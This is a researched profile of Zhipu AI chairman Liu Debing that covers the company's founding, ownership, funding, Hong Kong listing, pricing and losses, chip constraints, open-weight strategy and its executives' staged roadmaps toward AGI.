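# Liu Debing of Zhipu AI on China's path to AGI and the company's safety commitments

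## Who is Liu Debing, and what kind of company is Zhipu AI?

Liu Debing (刘德兵) is the chairman of Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that develops the GLM family of AI models and sells access to them. Zhipu came out of a research group at Tsinghua University in 2019. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, becoming the first developer of large language models anywhere to go public. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, it and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges.

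Liu's statements matter because he controls the company's largest block of votes and looks after its capital. He does not lead its research, and he discusses competition, prices and artificial general intelligence as the person who has to persuade investors to fund the work. He is therefore a good guide to the company's commercial plans, but probably a worse one to what its models will be able to do.

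### Origins and founders

Little has been published about Liu's career. According to *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026), a profile in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, he earned a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and joined Tsinghua as a senior engineer in 2013. There he met Tang Jie and Zhang Peng in the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory whose best-known product was AMiner, a search engine for academic research that has served more than 30 million users. Tang had completed his doctorate in the group in 2006 and later concentrated on AMiner. Zhang had joined after a master's degree in 2005.

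Accounts differ on whether Liu counts as a founder. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring* gives that title to Tang and calls Liu the chairman, and some reference works name only Tang and Li Juanzi, a Tsinghua computer scientist. CNN Indonesia's *Liu Debing, Bos AI China Pesaing OpenAI yang Berharta Rp470 T* (2026) includes Liu among the founders. The company's Hong Kong prospectus settles the question by listing Liu first in a founding team of six that also includes Li, Tang and Zhang.

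The prospectus also shows that Liu controlled about half the equity from the first day, though Tang was the scientific founder. The founders and two outside investors registered the company on 11 June 2019 with capital of RMB10 million. A partnership called Beijing Lianpai took 49.38% of the company. Liu was its general partner and held about 92.7% of it. He took a further 0.8% of the company in his own name, while Tang took 21.97% and Li 4%.

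Researchers sometimes translate Zhipu (智谱) as "Wisdom Spectrum". The company adopted the brand Z.ai for foreign markets in July 2025, listed under the English name Knowledge Atlas Technology, and changed that registered name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July 2026.

### Who does what, and who speaks

Caixin's profile says that Tang, the chief scientist, handles technology, Zhang, the chief executive, handles commercialisation, and Liu handles what it calls capital operations. At a company like Zhipu, that means finding money, dealing with shareholders and getting the shares listed. The board reflects this division. The Hong Kong financial data service etnet lists Liu as chairman and Zhang as chief executive, and does not list Tang among the directors. Liu's name appears under the announcements Zhipu makes to the stock exchange on the board's behalf.

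Their public statements roughly follow these roles. Tang usually speaks about models and research, Zhang about products and customers, and Liu to investors. In January 2026, for example, Liu discussed the company's prices with Bloomberg TV, in remarks that CGTN (2026) reported. Share sales are also Liu's area, but when Zhipu sold new shares in July 2026, Taibo's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026) featured in its headline Tang's comment on where the industry was heading.

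Caixin does not list safety in any of the three portfolios. Much of what circulates as "Zhipu's view" of AGI or its risks comes from Tang, Zhang Peng or former chief operating officer Zhang Fan, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to Liu.

### What the company makes

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, by predicting what is likely to come next. It contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model makes predictions about an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The model learns some grammar and chemistry this way because they help with prediction, without anyone writing in the rules or facts. The first GLM (General Language Model) was trained to predict, piece by piece, random stretches that had been cut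 out of a passage.

According to Caixin, Zhipu started on a smaller scale and decided to put everything into large models in May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. It took part in developing Wudao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, but found the training slow and very expensive and switched to smaller GLM models. In late 2021 it returned to larger models because those with more than 100 billion parameters did better on tasks outside their training. To afford this, it bought used graphics processors, the chips used to train such models, from game developers. It unveiled the resulting model, GLM-130B, in August 2022. After some internal discussion, it later decided to concentrate on tools that write software and carry out tasks, and less on conversation.

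GLM-130B was also an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters, run it on their own machines and modify it. Ollie Chang and Levi Li of the technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported in *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* that Zhipu released two more open-weight models in April 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. Zhipu also keeps some models' parameters private and sells use of those models through an API, a paid online service that runs on the developer's computers. A company can shut off an API customer who misuses a model, but it cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded. This affects every safety promise an open-weight developer makes.

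Many of Zhipu's customers are institutions that want to run its models on their own infrastructure. These installations brought in 84.5% of revenue in 2024, according to the company's pre-listing filing in Hong Kong.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so how close a company is to AGI depends partly on the definition it chooses. In its pre-listing document, Zhipu says its founders started the company on "the bold idea of pursuing innovation toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) in China". It also warns investors that AGI is at an early stage and that there are "substantial uncertainties" about whether it will come. Listing documents always carry such warnings, so this one doesn't show that the company has privately lost faith in AGI. Still, the wording is more cautious than what AI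 executives tend to say in interviews.

### Owners and funders

Before the listing, Chang and Li reported, Tang owned 7.4% of Zhipu directly. Liu owned only 0.26%, but a shareholding platform gave him another 17.4% of the votes. Tang, Liu, Li Juanzi, Zhang Peng and other allies together controlled almost 37%. The April 2025 filing with the mainland regulator described Zhipu as having no controlling shareholder, since no single person had a majority. By the time of the Hong Kong document, the group's share had fallen to 33.03%, but that document calls the same people controlling shareholders because they have agreed to vote together and Hong Kong's rules set the threshold at 30%.

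After the listing, etnet showed Liu with an interest in 20.82% of all shares, including shares he controls as well as those he owns. CNN Indonesia put his fortune at 470 trillion rupiah (tens of billions of US dollars) in July 2026. That estimate only makes sense if most of the partnership's shares count as his, because a quarter of one per cent of Zhipu has never been worth close to that much.

Sources differ on how much money Zhipu raised before it went public. Chang and Li give more than RMB16 billion in about 15 rounds, while Zhipu's pre-listing document gives just over RMB8.36 billion in eight. The company's figure is safer to use because auditors and a sponsoring bank had to work on that document.

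The early backers were mostly private. Chang and Li list the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Ant Group, the phone maker Xiaomi, and venture capital firms such as Qiming, Legend Capital and Hillhouse. Then the balance shifted towards local government. The prospectus gives the sums for some of the larger investments:

| Investor | Connection | Amount (RMB million) | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
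| Meituan | Private | 300 | July 2023 |
| Tencent | Private | 200 | August 2024 |
| Prosperity7 | Venture arm of the oil company Saudi Aramco | 213 | November 2024 |
| Beijing AI industry fund | Beijing | 200 | November 2024 |
| Zhongguancun Science City fund | Beijing | 500 | December 2024 |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Beijing | 300 | December 2024 |
| Haihe fund | Tianjin | 950 | December 2024 |
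| Zhuhai Huafa | Zhuhai | 500, as notes that later became shares | January and March 2025 |

Zhipu raised RMB1.92 billion in December 2024, including RMB1.75 billion from the three Beijing and Tianjin funds. A month later the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. Zhipu raised another RMB1 billion in March 2025, and Chang and Li link two state-backed investors from Hangzhou to that round.

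Chinese cities often invest in this way to attract business, and may have done so with Zhipu. The company set up a Tianjin subsidiary in October 2024 with registered capital of RMB950 million, the same amount that the Haihe fund invested two months later. In May 2025, soon after the investment from Hangzhou, Zhipu won a government contract worth RMB61 million for projects in that city. Neither fact proves that there was a deal. Local governments seem to be Zhipu's investors and customers more than its controllers, because the founders' group holds the votes and the largest outside shareholder that etnet shows is Legend Capital, with 6.16%. City governments also like to share the credit for Zhipu's success. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presents the listing as proof that Beijing is a global leader in large models.

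Liu has said very little about any of this. The closest to a statement is in Cyberport's press release from the day of the listing, *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026). Cyberport is a technology park that the Hong Kong government owns outright, and Zhipu had moved in the year before. Liu's remarks were courtesies to a host. Liu thanked the government and the park for their foresight and support, credited Cyberport with connecting the company to global capital and talent, and promised to keep working at the frontier of AGI. Liu has made no known public statement on the money from Beijing, Tianjin, Hangzhou or Zhuhai, or on what those cities expect in return.

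### The listing and the share price

Zhipu listed under Hong Kong's rules for specialist technology companies because its losses, which were many times its revenue, kept it from meeting the exchange's ordinary financial tests. It sold 37.42 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at HK$51.8 billion (US$6.7 billion), as Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported. The sale raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised the company.

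About HK$3 billion of that, or roughly 70%, came from cornerstone investors, according to Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments*. Cornerstone investors are institutions that agree before an offering opens to buy a fixed amount at the offer price and not to sell for some months afterwards. Their commitments reassure other buyers but leave few shares to trade, which can make the price volatile. Zhipu earmarked about 70% of the proceeds for research on its models.

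At the end of its first day of trading, the company was worth about HK$57 billion. On 22 June 2026, days after the release of the model GLM-5.2, the share price touched HK$2,980, more than 25 times the offer price. Caixin's *智谱三杰* (2026) put Zhipu's market value at that moment above HK$1.3 trillion, more than Meituan and Xiaomi combined, and noted that investors and brokers had begun to call it "China's Anthropic", after the American developer of the Claude models.

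In July the company raised HK$31.4 billion by placing 19.78 million new shares with investors at HK$1,588 each, a little over half the June peak. It raised about seven times as much as in its original listing, while selling roughly half as many shares. By 1 September its market value had fallen to about HK$550 billion, less than half its June level but still about ten times its value at the original offer price.

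## How does Liu expect Chinese AI companies to compete with American ones?

Liu expects Chinese AI companies to win on price. He told Bloomberg TV in his January interview, as CGTN reported, that "hyper-competition" had already pushed prices down in China and that users abroad would recognise the value as Zhipu expanded. "A price point one-seventh of rivals gives us a clear advantage," he said. He also predicted that American AI companies would eventually have to give up profit to compete on price, as Chinese ones already did.

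By August 2026 the leading American companies were indeed undercutting each other. But Zhipu had roughly doubled its average API price since January, contrary to what one would expect from Liu's argument.

### Where the low prices came from

The figure of one-seventh refers to Zhipu's GLM Coding Plan, a subscription that gives software developers a model for writing and repairing code. It cost as little as RMB20 (less than US$3) a month, about a seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude. By late 2025, according to CGTN, 150,000 developers in 184 countries were paying for it, and it was bringing in more than RMB100 million a year. That averages at least RMB55 a month per subscriber, so many must have been paying well above the entry price.

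Prices for Chinese AI models had collapsed in the spring of 2024. Developers charge for API use by the token, a fragment of text; 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words. TechNode's *Price war in China's AI field expanded* (2024) reported that Alibaba Cloud cut its prices by up to 97% in May and offered to process two million tokens for RMB1. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had promised a very cheap model a few days earlier, and Baidu responded to Alibaba by making two of its models free.

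Zhipu also cut prices twice in about a month. Its most advanced model at the time still cost RMB1 for every 10,000 input tokens, or 200 times Alibaba's headline rate. Zhang Peng attributed the discounts to improvements in the models' core technology, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI announces second price cut in a month* (2024). If he was right, some of the fall in Chinese prices reflected lower costs rather than sacrificed profit, and the same may be true of the American price cuts.

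### How the forecast has held up

Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its most capable model, Fable 5. Both were trying to keep customers who had begun switching to cheaper Chinese models, the mechanism Liu had described. However, Ars Technica singled out Moonshot and DeepSeek, not Zhipu, and it isn't clear that the American companies were giving up profit, because a model that costs half as much to run can sell at half the price with the same margin.

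Zhipu raised the price of its Coding Plan by at least 30% from 12 February 2026, the day it released GLM-5, and ended the discount for first-time buyers, according to the technology news site DoNews. After a 30% rise, a plan that had been a seventh of Claude's price would still be less than a fifth of it. But Zhipu was also short of computing power that month, which made cheap subscriptions hard to defend. Ten days later it apologised to subscribers for opaque rules and a clumsy upgrade process, and offered refunds. When it launched GLM-5.1 in April, DoNews described the coding price as benchmarked against Claude's.

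By the end of August, the average price of Zhipu's API had risen about 101% since the start of the year, while customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens, according to the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Some of the price rise may reflect customers moving to more expensive models, but Zhipu said it had also raised prices as its models improved. It argued that a token used to fix a fault in live software is worth far more than one used for casual chat, so it can charge more for a model that can do harder work.

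That differs from the commercial theory Liu gave Bloomberg. Both can hold as long as Zhipu stays cheaper than the best American models, but customers are then buying partly for quality, and Zhipu has to keep up with the frontier to continue charging for its models.

Later in August, Zhipu also went back to cutting prices, releasing GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2. Zhipu said the new model performed better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put its cost at about 4.5 US cents per task, against roughly 20 cents for Zhipu's main models. Before the release, Zhipu had offered it anonymously, as "Ox-Alpha", on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. Within a week it was the most heavily used model there. The developers did not know whose it was, so Zhipu's name can't explain its popularity. But anonymous test models on OpenRouter are usually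 free, so its popularity is probably better evidence of demand for a good free model than of what people would pay.

Zhipu therefore finished the summer with an expensive flagship and a much cheaper model beneath it, rather like OpenAI and Anthropic.

Competition at home has also cost Zhipu money. Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices and racing to launch new models. Zhipu's revenue for the first half of the year was about 30% below Bloomberg's forecast of RMB1.35 billion. Wei (2026), in *单月收入9亿，够智谱敬自己一杯了*, attributed the shortfall partly to the price war and partly to GLM-5.2 catching on only in mid-June, too late to add much to half-year revenue. Liu treats China's price competition as preparation for foreign markets, but Zhipu's domestic rivals have had the same preparation and can sell abroad too.

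### Profit and losses

In January Liu said that profitability was not a priority and that the company's focus was on advancing AGI, according to CGTN. He is not known to have set a date for either. The accounts since then show very fast growth and continuing heavy losses:

| | First half of 2025 | Full year 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue (RMB million) | 190.9 | 724 | 953.9 |
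| Net loss (RMB million) | 2,358 | 4,698 | 2,072 |
| API share of revenue | 15.2% | 26.3% | 86.5% |
| Gross margin | 50.0% | 41.0% | 26.4% |
| Gross margin on API sales | -0.4% | 18.9% | 24.6% |

The half-year figures are from Zhipu's interim announcement, and the full-year figures are from DoNews and CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026).

Liu described the first half of 2026 with the phrase "capability delivery". The announcement similarly says that the company's models had gone from suggesting lines of code to completing whole engineering projects, and that customers had begun to pay for continuous use instead of buying a single installation.

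Zhipu's net loss shrank by 12.1%, but only because an accounting charge fell. Before the listing, some investors could make Zhipu buy back their shares, and the company had to record any growth in that liability as a loss. Those rights ended with the listing, so the charge fell from RMB429 million in the first half of 2025 to RMB22 million a year later. Excluding that charge, share-based pay and listing costs, the loss grew by 12.1%, from RMB1.75 billion to RMB1.96 billion.

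The fall in Zhipu's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service) looks worse than it is, because it came mostly from growth in API sales. These rose from 15% of revenue to 86.5%, and they carry a lower margin because Zhipu pays for the computing. When it installs a model on a customer's own machines, the customer normally supplies the computing power. The margin on installations also fell, from 59.1% to 37.9%, but the overall margin would have dropped to about 29% even without that decline. Meanwhile, the API business went from selling slightly below cost to keeping about a quarter of its revenue.

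Research spending is the larger problem. Zhipu spent RMB2.13 billion on it in the half-year, more than eight times its gross profit.

Jia Lele (2026), in *智谱的增长，下一步看什么？*, reported that the annualised revenue of Zhipu's online platform rose from US$250 million at the end of March to US$1.6 billion at the end of August. The second figure is August's revenue, about US$133 million, multiplied by twelve. Zhipu took nearly as much in that month as in the whole first half of the year. Jia cautioned against treating the annualised figure as income from long subscriptions, because Zhipu books 89.6% of its revenue at a single point in time, mostly as customers use the service, and they can stop using it.

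Six months at August's pace would bring in roughly RMB5.4 billion. At the first half's API margin, that would leave about RMB1.3 billion, well short of research spending. But the gap is closing fast enough that Zhipu might break even before there is agreement that AGI has arrived, provided its research budget doesn't grow just as fast. Liu's order of priorities would then matter less than it seemed to in January.

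Until that happens, investors have to cover the difference. Zhipu had RMB4 billion in cash at the end of June, along with RMB2.2 billion in bank loans. The share placement in July raised enough to fund almost seven years of losses at the first half's adjusted rate. In September, 钛媒体's *50亿美元融资背后，智谱在赌一个怎样的未来？* (2026) discussed a US$5 billion financing. DoNews put Liu's pay for 2025 at RMB157 million, more than a fifth of the company's revenue that year, although totals of this kind often consist largely of share awards.

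### The Entity List and Chinese chips

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that they were advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Suppliers now need a licence to provide Zhipu with anything that falls under US export rules, including some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and the department refuses applications by default. The listing does not stop people abroad from using Zhipu's models.

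The United States had already restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to all of China in October 2022. The listing mainly cut Zhipu off from the weaker American chips and other technology that Chinese rivals not on the list could still buy.

Zhipu replied that it strongly opposed the decision, which it said had no factual basis. It also said that the listing would not substantially affect its business, because it had mastered the core technology of large models at every stage. Liu has made no known public comment of his own on the decision.

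The claim about Zhipu's business was easier to believe in early 2025 than it is now. Most of the company's revenue then came from installations on customers' machines, so it didn't have to obtain most of the chips itself. It has to do so now that it has switched to selling API access, and it made that change just as its access to American hardware narrowed. Qianer Liu and Juro Osawa of The Information reported in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* that surging demand and US export controls had made computing a growing constraint. According to three people who knew of the plan, Zhipu was considering a chip of its own and had made preliminary enquiries with Chinese design firms.

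For now, Zhipu relies on chips that Chinese companies already make. In its interim announcement, the company said it was running models on more than 100,000 of them and its cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year. GLM-5.3-Flash was the first model it had served to very large numbers of users entirely from a Chinese cluster.

The main difficulty was memory. Chinese chips hold less data than Zhipu would like and move it more slowly, which is a particular problem when a model has to handle a million tokens of text at once. Zhipu's engineers reduced data movement by doing extra calculation, and spread the work across more machines to make up for the limited memory on each. They also split the service into three groups of machines: one to process images and other non-text input, one to read the user's request and one to write the answer. Each group can expand as demand requires.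 Zhipu said these changes tripled performance on the same hardware and made the cost of coding work comparable to that on mainstream imported chips.

Those are the company's own measurements, and they concern inference, the running of a finished model. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work closely together for weeks, so good results in inference do not guarantee success in training.

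Limited computing power also affects how Zhipu improves its models. GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 all build on one base model, which Zhipu finished training in January 2026. The improvements came mostly from post-training, in which a model already trained on a large body of text practises particular tasks and gets feedback on the results. At the results meeting on 31 August, an analyst asked about the criticism that post-training was all Zhipu could do. Tang Jie answered that it was a deliberate choice, given the data and computing power available, according to National Business Daily's *智谱回应"只会后训练"质疑* (2026).

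Liu said Zhipu allocates resources to whichever factor it judges to offer the highest return at the time: the size of the base model, the depth of its reasoning, the amount of further training or the tasks it practises on. He thought post-training still had considerable room for improvement, but that once Zhipu had exhausted those improvements, further growth would have to come from a better base model, and the next one was already under way.

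The best evidence for this approach is GLM-5.3. It has the same design and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu changed only the amount of post-training. In the company's own coding test, the model's completion rate for whole tasks rose by more than 50%. An outside test would be more convincing, but the comparison suggests that Zhipu can make real progress without a larger model. However, an American competitor with more chips can do the same post-training and also build a larger model.

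### Why Zhipu gives its models away

Zhipu has released model weights since 2022. An early licence, for GLM-130B, allowed only non-commercial research. In 2023 the company released a six-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop. In July 2025 it put its flagship, GLM-4.5, under the permissive MIT licence, and it has continued with open releases for the GLM-5 series.

Liu has made no known public statement on why the company open-sources its models, but Zhang Peng gave some reasons in an interview with the Chinese newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times) when GLM-4.5 came out. He called open source a major strategic direction for research and for the country, and said he hoped the release would prompt industry and academics to reconsider the prospects for AGI. He also recalled that Apple and OpenAI had downloaded the 2022 model to compare it with others. None of these points explains how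 the company can fund new models while giving away existing ones.

Giving away model weights can bring Zhipu business because large models are expensive to run. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Developers can download the weights for free, test them and build products around them, but most will then want somebody else to run the model, and Zhipu's API is an obvious choice. In its interim announcement, the company added that it needs wide distribution to get feedback from real tasks, which helps it train better models. It also argued that outside confirmation of its security work helps businesses decide whether to adopt its models.

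The MIT licence lets other companies run Zhipu's model and sell access to it without paying Zhipu. A host with cheaper chips can charge less, which should limit how far Zhipu can raise prices. Yet Zhipu doubled its average price, which suggests that many customers value something besides the weights, perhaps early access to new versions or the tools in the Coding Plan. Free weights may also reduce revenue from its older business of installing models for institutions, since a capable technical team can now do that itself. Zhipu instead attributes the fall in that revenue to its being more selective about projects and to some customers moving to the API.

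Open models also support what Zhipu calls "sovereign AI", which means helping other governments build AI systems that they control and run on national infrastructure. A government that holds the weights does not have to worry that a foreign supplier will switch the model off. CGTN reported that Zhipu leads an alliance for this purpose with ten Southeast Asian countries and ten that belong to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure investment. OpenAI named Zhipu as a major rival in a 2025 report on Chinese AI.

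The offer suits countries that distrust both Washington and Beijing, but the known revenue is small. Southeast Asia brought in RMB17.9 million in the first half of 2025, about 11% of Zhipu's revenue from local installations. Sovereign systems would normally be installed locally, and a year later local installations had shrunk to 13.5% of the company's sales.

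## What stages towards AGI has Zhipu set out, and how far does it say it has come?

Zhipu's clearest account of the stages towards AGI has five levels: language, solving complex problems, using tools, self-learning and surpassing humans. Zhang Fan, then chief operating officer, presented it in December 2024. He thought there had been at least some progress on the first four, and said Zhipu was already working on self-learning.

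Liu is not known to have given his own version of these levels. The closest he has come was at the listing ceremony in January 2026, when he said the company's aim since its founding had been to enable machines to think like humans (China Daily, 2026), a company slogan that includes no stages. Zhang Fan's colleagues have since given lists that differ from his, so Zhipu's account of its progress depends on which executive is speaking.

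### The five levels

Zhang set out the levels in a conference speech that the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2024) published in edited form.

A system at level 1 can use ordinary language. Zhang said that Zhipu already did this very well and that models could more or less pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. He mentioned no test for the other levels.

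At Level 2, the system has to solve complex problems by breaking them into parts and working through them before it answers. Zhang compared the change to psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. He thought this ability had begun to appear, but his example was OpenAI's o1 model.

At level 3 the system uses tools. In function calling, for example, a model turns part of a task into a request to another program, reads the result and continues. Zhang said Zhipu's agent could also operate the screens of phones, PCs and even cars as a person would. This is useful because a lot of software can only be used through its on-screen interface.

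Level 4 is self-learning. Zhang argued that models improve as people label data for them, which roughly means supplying the right answers, but that once a model is as good as those people, further improvement has to come from somewhere else. He saw early progress in work on superintelligence and on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI that is more capable than its makers. He said Zhipu was attempting this level with two projects, GLM-Zero and GLM-OS.

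At level 5, AI surpasses humans and can investigate ultimate questions such as the laws of science and the origin of the world. Zhang conceded that nobody had defined this level very clearly, but he described the overall path as clear.

### How the levels compare with OpenAI's

Zhang introduced the scheme as Zhipu's own understanding of a ranking OpenAI had already produced. The following year, he said Zhipu aligned with OpenAI's roadmap, according to TechNode (2025). TechNode dates that roadmap to 2023, but the correct year is probably 2024, which *AGI ASI*, an online primer that also lists OpenAI's stages, gives.

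| Level | Zhipu (Zhang Fan, 2024) | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Language | Chatbot |
| 2 | Solving complex problems | Reasoner |
| 3 | Using tools | Agent |
| 4 | Self-learning | Innovator |
| 5 | Surpassing humans | Organiser |

The first three levels of OpenAI's and Zhipu's scales match closely, but the later ones describe different things. OpenAI defines an innovator by what it produces, as a system that helps people to invent, whereas Zhipu defines the same level by how the system improves. A model could meet either criterion without meeting the other. It might help to find a new drug without learning anything after its release, or it might teach itself but only get better at Go.

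Zhipu's scheme places scientific discovery one level later than OpenAI's does. Zhang's 2024 speech has no equivalent of OpenAI's last stage, in which AI does the work of a whole organisation. But in TechNode's summary of his 2025 remarks, the final stage is "collective intelligence", which sounds more like OpenAI's last stage than the one Zhang described in 2024.

### Where GLM-5.2 would stand

GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, is a good test of the scheme because there is plenty of evidence about what it can do. Caixin reported that it can take in a million tokens at once, up from 200,000 for its predecessor. In late June it ranked second in the world on Code Arena's list for building websites, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. (In his 2024 speech Zhang Fan had called a million the basic threshold for a model, so the one before this fell short of his standard.)

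Zhipu has clearly reached levels 1 and 2, since a model that couldn't follow a request or break down a programming problem would not have come second. It has probably reached level 3 too, because it built the GLM-5 series for agents that plan a piece of software, run tests on it and fix what fails.

The difficulties begin with self-learning. Tang Jie explained part of the training method in a January 2026 talk, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). After users found that GLM-4.5 could not program a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies, Zhipu collected many programming environments for its models to practise in. The model attempts a task, a computer checks whether the result works, and training strengthens whatever led to success. By the time of GLM-5 there were more than 10,000 such environments, according to the *Annual Results Announcement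 for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which Zhipu published under its listing name, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

Nobody has to label the answers in this kind of training, so it solves the problem Zhang Fan described, at least for tasks a computer can check. On a loose reading, GLM-5.2 has reached level 4. But engineers still choose the tasks and decide when training stops, and the finished model's parameters do not change as customers use it. Tang listed continuous learning among the things current models did badly. On a strict reading, GLM-5.2 is still at level 3. Zhang's speech does not make clear which reading is right, and the same doubt applies to GLM-5.3, which improved through more training of this general kind.

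Level 5 is even vaguer. GLM-5.2 already surpasses humans in one respect, because it can write a web page faster than a person can. But a coding ranking doesn't show whether it can address questions about the origin of the world.

AI systems also don't always reach the levels in order. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. There is a strong case that this put it at level 4, but it could not hold a conversation, so it had not reached level 1.

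### Two later lists

Tang presented a different set of five stages in the same January talk, at a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua hosted two days after the listing. He based them on human development. Children first memorise knowledge and then learn to reason, and Tang thought machines would go on to self-learning, self-awareness and perhaps consciousness. By self-awareness he meant that a machine could explain why it had produced something and what its goals were. He called this very difficult, but was "somewhat supportive" of the idea that large models could achieve it.

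He also gave rough dates for the early part. In 2020 models could answer only basic questions, according to Deep News' *Zhipu Founder Tang Jie*, and in 2021 and 2022 further training enabled them to do simple arithmetic. From 2025 their scores rose quickly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive, uses nearly the same list but names the early levels after training methods. Asia Business Outlook's *Zhipu AI Bets on Enterprise AI over China Subscription Model* gives his version as pre-training, alignment, self-learning, self-cognition and consciousness. He equates self-learning with reinforcement learning and thinks the industry has invested too little in it.

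Tool use has disappeared from both lists, and self-learning has moved from fourth place to third. By Zhang Peng's definition, GLM-5.2 has reached self-learning, because Zhipu trained it with reinforcement learning. So saying that a Zhipu model is "at level 3" could mean that it uses tools or that it teaches itself, depending on who is making the claim.

The top level has changed even more. Zhang Fan's levels all concern what a system can do, whereas consciousness, at least as most philosophers use the word, concerns whether there is anything it is like to be the system, and good performance can't settle that. Including consciousness also fits badly with Zhang Peng's other statements. In an interview translated in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he discussed defining AGI by behaviour, as Turing did for intelligence, and then working backwards to the abilities a model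 needs. That method can't produce a plan for consciousness unless somebody first decides which behaviour would count as evidence of it.

### Definition, forecast or product plan?

The five levels don't work well as a definition of AGI. Zhang Fan did not say at which level AGI begins, though his remarks about superintelligence under self-learning suggest that he put it near that level. In the interview that Geopolitechs translated, Zhang Peng told Fang Sanwen, founder of the investment platform Xueqiu, that AGI has no authoritative definition and that Zhipu has its own. He said a common view is that AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities. He thought AGI, sensibly defined, was very probably achievable, and that the real question was how long it would take.

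A usable definition would need tests that a model could pass or fail. *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), an analysis of Zhipu's plans by the Chinese technology commentary outlet 字母榜, cites a possible test for the top level from *From AGI to ASI*, a report that Google published in June 2026. The test is whether an AI with only the information available in Einstein's time could work out general relativity. It would be hard to run fairly, because later physics would have to be kept out of the training data, but a model could fail it. Zhipu has set no test this definite for its levels.

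The scheme predicts the order of the stages, with tool use before self-learning, but gives no dates. Tang and Zhang Peng have since dropped that order.

The levels make most sense as a product plan. Zhang Fan gave the speech to explain how businesses could use large models, and he tied the higher levels to products Zhipu had built or was building, with a phone-operating agent for tool use and GLM-Zero and GLM-OS for self-learning. The annual results announcement, which the board that Liu chairs issued in 2026, sets out a separate sequence that is openly about products. It starts with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and the model writes it. Next comes "agentic engineering", in which the model also plans and tests the work, then "digital engineers" that can improve themselves, and finally tasks that a model completes over a long period without losing track of what it is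 doing.

The same document includes a formula:

AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale

According to the announcement, the upper bound of intelligence determines pricing power. The formula is therefore close to price times quantity, which is how any company calculates revenue. It may be a sound guide to Zhipu's business, but it can't measure progress towards AGI, because the result rises whenever customers use more tokens, even if the models are no cleverer.

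### Forecasts of superintelligence

Zhipu's executives have been cautious about dates. When the company released GLM-4.6 on 30 September 2025, Zhang Peng said the concept of superintelligence was too vague to pin to a timeline, The Express Tribune reported. He thought reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people "in one or several aspects" while "still falling far short in many areas".

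The first half of that forecast is almost certain to hold, since computers overtook the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. The second half could turn out to be wrong, and it is fairly conservative for the head of a company founded to build AGI. The forecast also shows a weakness of any single ladder of stages, which has no place for a system that is far above people at some things and far below them at others. DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* deals with this by grading a system's capability and generality separately.

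Tang took a similar view in January. He said computers can store more than people, write more complicated logic and search faster, and that these abilities together might exceed human ones "in certain areas". He also thought China's gap with the United States might still be widening, even if Chinese open models seem to have caught up, because most American models are closed and the comparison leaves out what their makers haven't released.

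### The "Touch High" letter

By July Tang sounded more ambitious. In a letter dated 11 July 2026, *巨浪已来* ("The great wave has arrived"), he announced a plan called "Touch High", under which Zhipu would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial returns. Liu had given the same order of priorities in January. Tang wrote that anything less than reaching the summit would be failure. He addressed the letter to staff and to partners who care about the future of AI, and a Chinese news outlet had the text the same day, though the press called it an internal letter.

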